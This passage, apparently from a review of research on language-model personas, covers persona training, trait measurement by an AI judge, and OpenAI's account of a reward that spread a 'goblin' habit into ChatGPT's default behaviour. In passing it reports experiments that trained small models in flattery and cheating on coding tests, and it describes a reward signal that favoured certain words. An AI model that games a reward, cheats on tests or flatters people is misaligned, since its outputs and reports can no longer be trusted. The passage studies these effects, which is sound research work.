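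Letting each model continue its own conversation preserves the difference between the models, but the judge's verdict on the fifth reply then depends partly on the four before it. This is the right comparison for finding out what a user would experience. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the earlier replies, the researcher can have both models continue both conversations. The model that wrote the earlier replies then becomes another factor in the crossed design, alongside the model writing the fifth reply and the persona instruction.

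A model's earlier replies also change its behavior. When Tian asked Gemma 3 27B for a random digit, it usually answered 3 in a fresh conversation (94% of the time) but 7 in a long one (77%). Profiles from fresh conversations, including Parikh's, may therefore not describe how the same model behaves later in a conversation. A conversation can also weaken the effect of an instruction, as when the ADHD personas faded over 18 turns.

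### Training a persona

Developers can change the default character itself by training the model further. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method for this in *Open Character Training* and tested it with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each persona, they trained a separate version of each of three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

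The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following these statements. The small model answers the same prompts without them, and training makes it more likely to write like the larger model and less like its old self.
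3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on these texts.

Maiya and colleagues measured a model's personality by its choices, because asking a model to describe itself is unreliable. They gave the model two traits drawn at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged from the answer which trait it had chosen. They collected 25,000 such choices, in which each trait appeared about 330 times, and calculated Elo scores by treating the chosen trait as the winner.

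Before training, the three models had noticeably different preferences. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama was more often colloquial, and Gemma tended to be excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving persona.

This is good evidence that training can give different models a similar character, but the two correlations probably exaggerate the change. Before training, most traits scored close to 1,000, so small random errors could easily reorder them and lower the correlation. Training spread the scores out, which made the rankings more reliable as well as more alike. The model also chooses between two given traits in the test, so the test measures something slightly different from how the model writes when nobody mentions traits.

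A further weakness is that GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge. It wrote the answers that all three models learned to imitate, so some of the convergence may be towards GLM's way of expressing love. Sun and colleagues similarly found that two models became much harder to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

Models generally kept a persona more reliably when they had been trained on it than when it came only from a system prompt. When a later message encouraged them to drop the persona, the prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant, while the trained models stayed in character more often.

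Maiya and colleagues also tested the effect of earlier conversation. The original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier identifying the persona from the second reply scored 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. Without the third training step, it scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. One earlier reply in a different style was therefore not enough to undo the training, although Tian's models had four such replies to imitate and had not been deliberately trained to have a persona.

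In a blinded comparison, GLM 4.5 Air picked the trained version as more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of pairs for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept only the verdicts that didn't change. But the trained models had learned from GLM's own writing, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style. This bias can't fully explain the benefit of the third training step, because the versions without that step had also learned from GLM's writing and still lost 75% to 88% of their comparisons with the fully trained ones. All three models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

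### The goblins in ChatGPT

Training a persona can also change how a model writes when nobody has asked for that persona. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened in ChatGPT, which let users choose a personality. The system prompt for one personality, Nerdy, specified "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The model was using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors. With GPT-5.4, the habit became common enough to trace. The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the persona.

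The cause was a reward that OpenAI had used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, though presumably from a much lower starting point.

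According to OpenAI, the habit spread because the model wrote more answers with goblins in them, some of these answers became training data, and later training made the habit stronger. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

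OpenAI was reconstructing events in a product where many things had changed at once. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. They trained each model to use the word "goblin" under one system prompt and counted how often it did so under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", "goblin" appeared in 56% of Qwen's answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 51%.

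The habit spread less to other prompts when the training prompt called up a persona further from the model's default. Zhao and colleagues measured this distance by comparing the model's internal activity with and without the prompt. They trained 120 model versions, using 15 prompts and four habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests. Distance correlated with how well the habit stayed confined to its training prompt, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They suggest that every persona draws on a shared default, so training that changes the default affects them all.

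One of Zhao and colleagues' prompts was for a "playful mentor", which sounds a lot like Nerdy. After goblin training under that prompt, Qwen's goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. This fits the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses but not their later increase without Nerdy, which the reuse of answers as training data could explain. Zhao and colleagues also found that a habit spreads more widely if the model has already had other training without a system prompt, and commercial models go through many stages of training.

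Penalising any change in the model's answers when it had no system prompt confined the habit to the training prompt. Qwen still said "goblin" in 61% of answers under that prompt, but in fewer than 5% under the others. A developer who wants optional personalities without changing the default could use a similar penalty.

The episode makes it harder to say whether a trait belongs to the model or comes from the prompt. The goblin references began with a persona instruction, but by GPT-5.5 they appeared without one, so a judge who described them as part of the model's default character would have been right. The judge would also have needed many answers to notice them, because even after a large increase, a rare word can easily fall below the threshold that tools such as VibeCheck use to discard uncommon traits.

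OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to curb GPT-5.5's remaining mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so a researcher could run the model with and without it and measure how much the instruction reduces those mentions.
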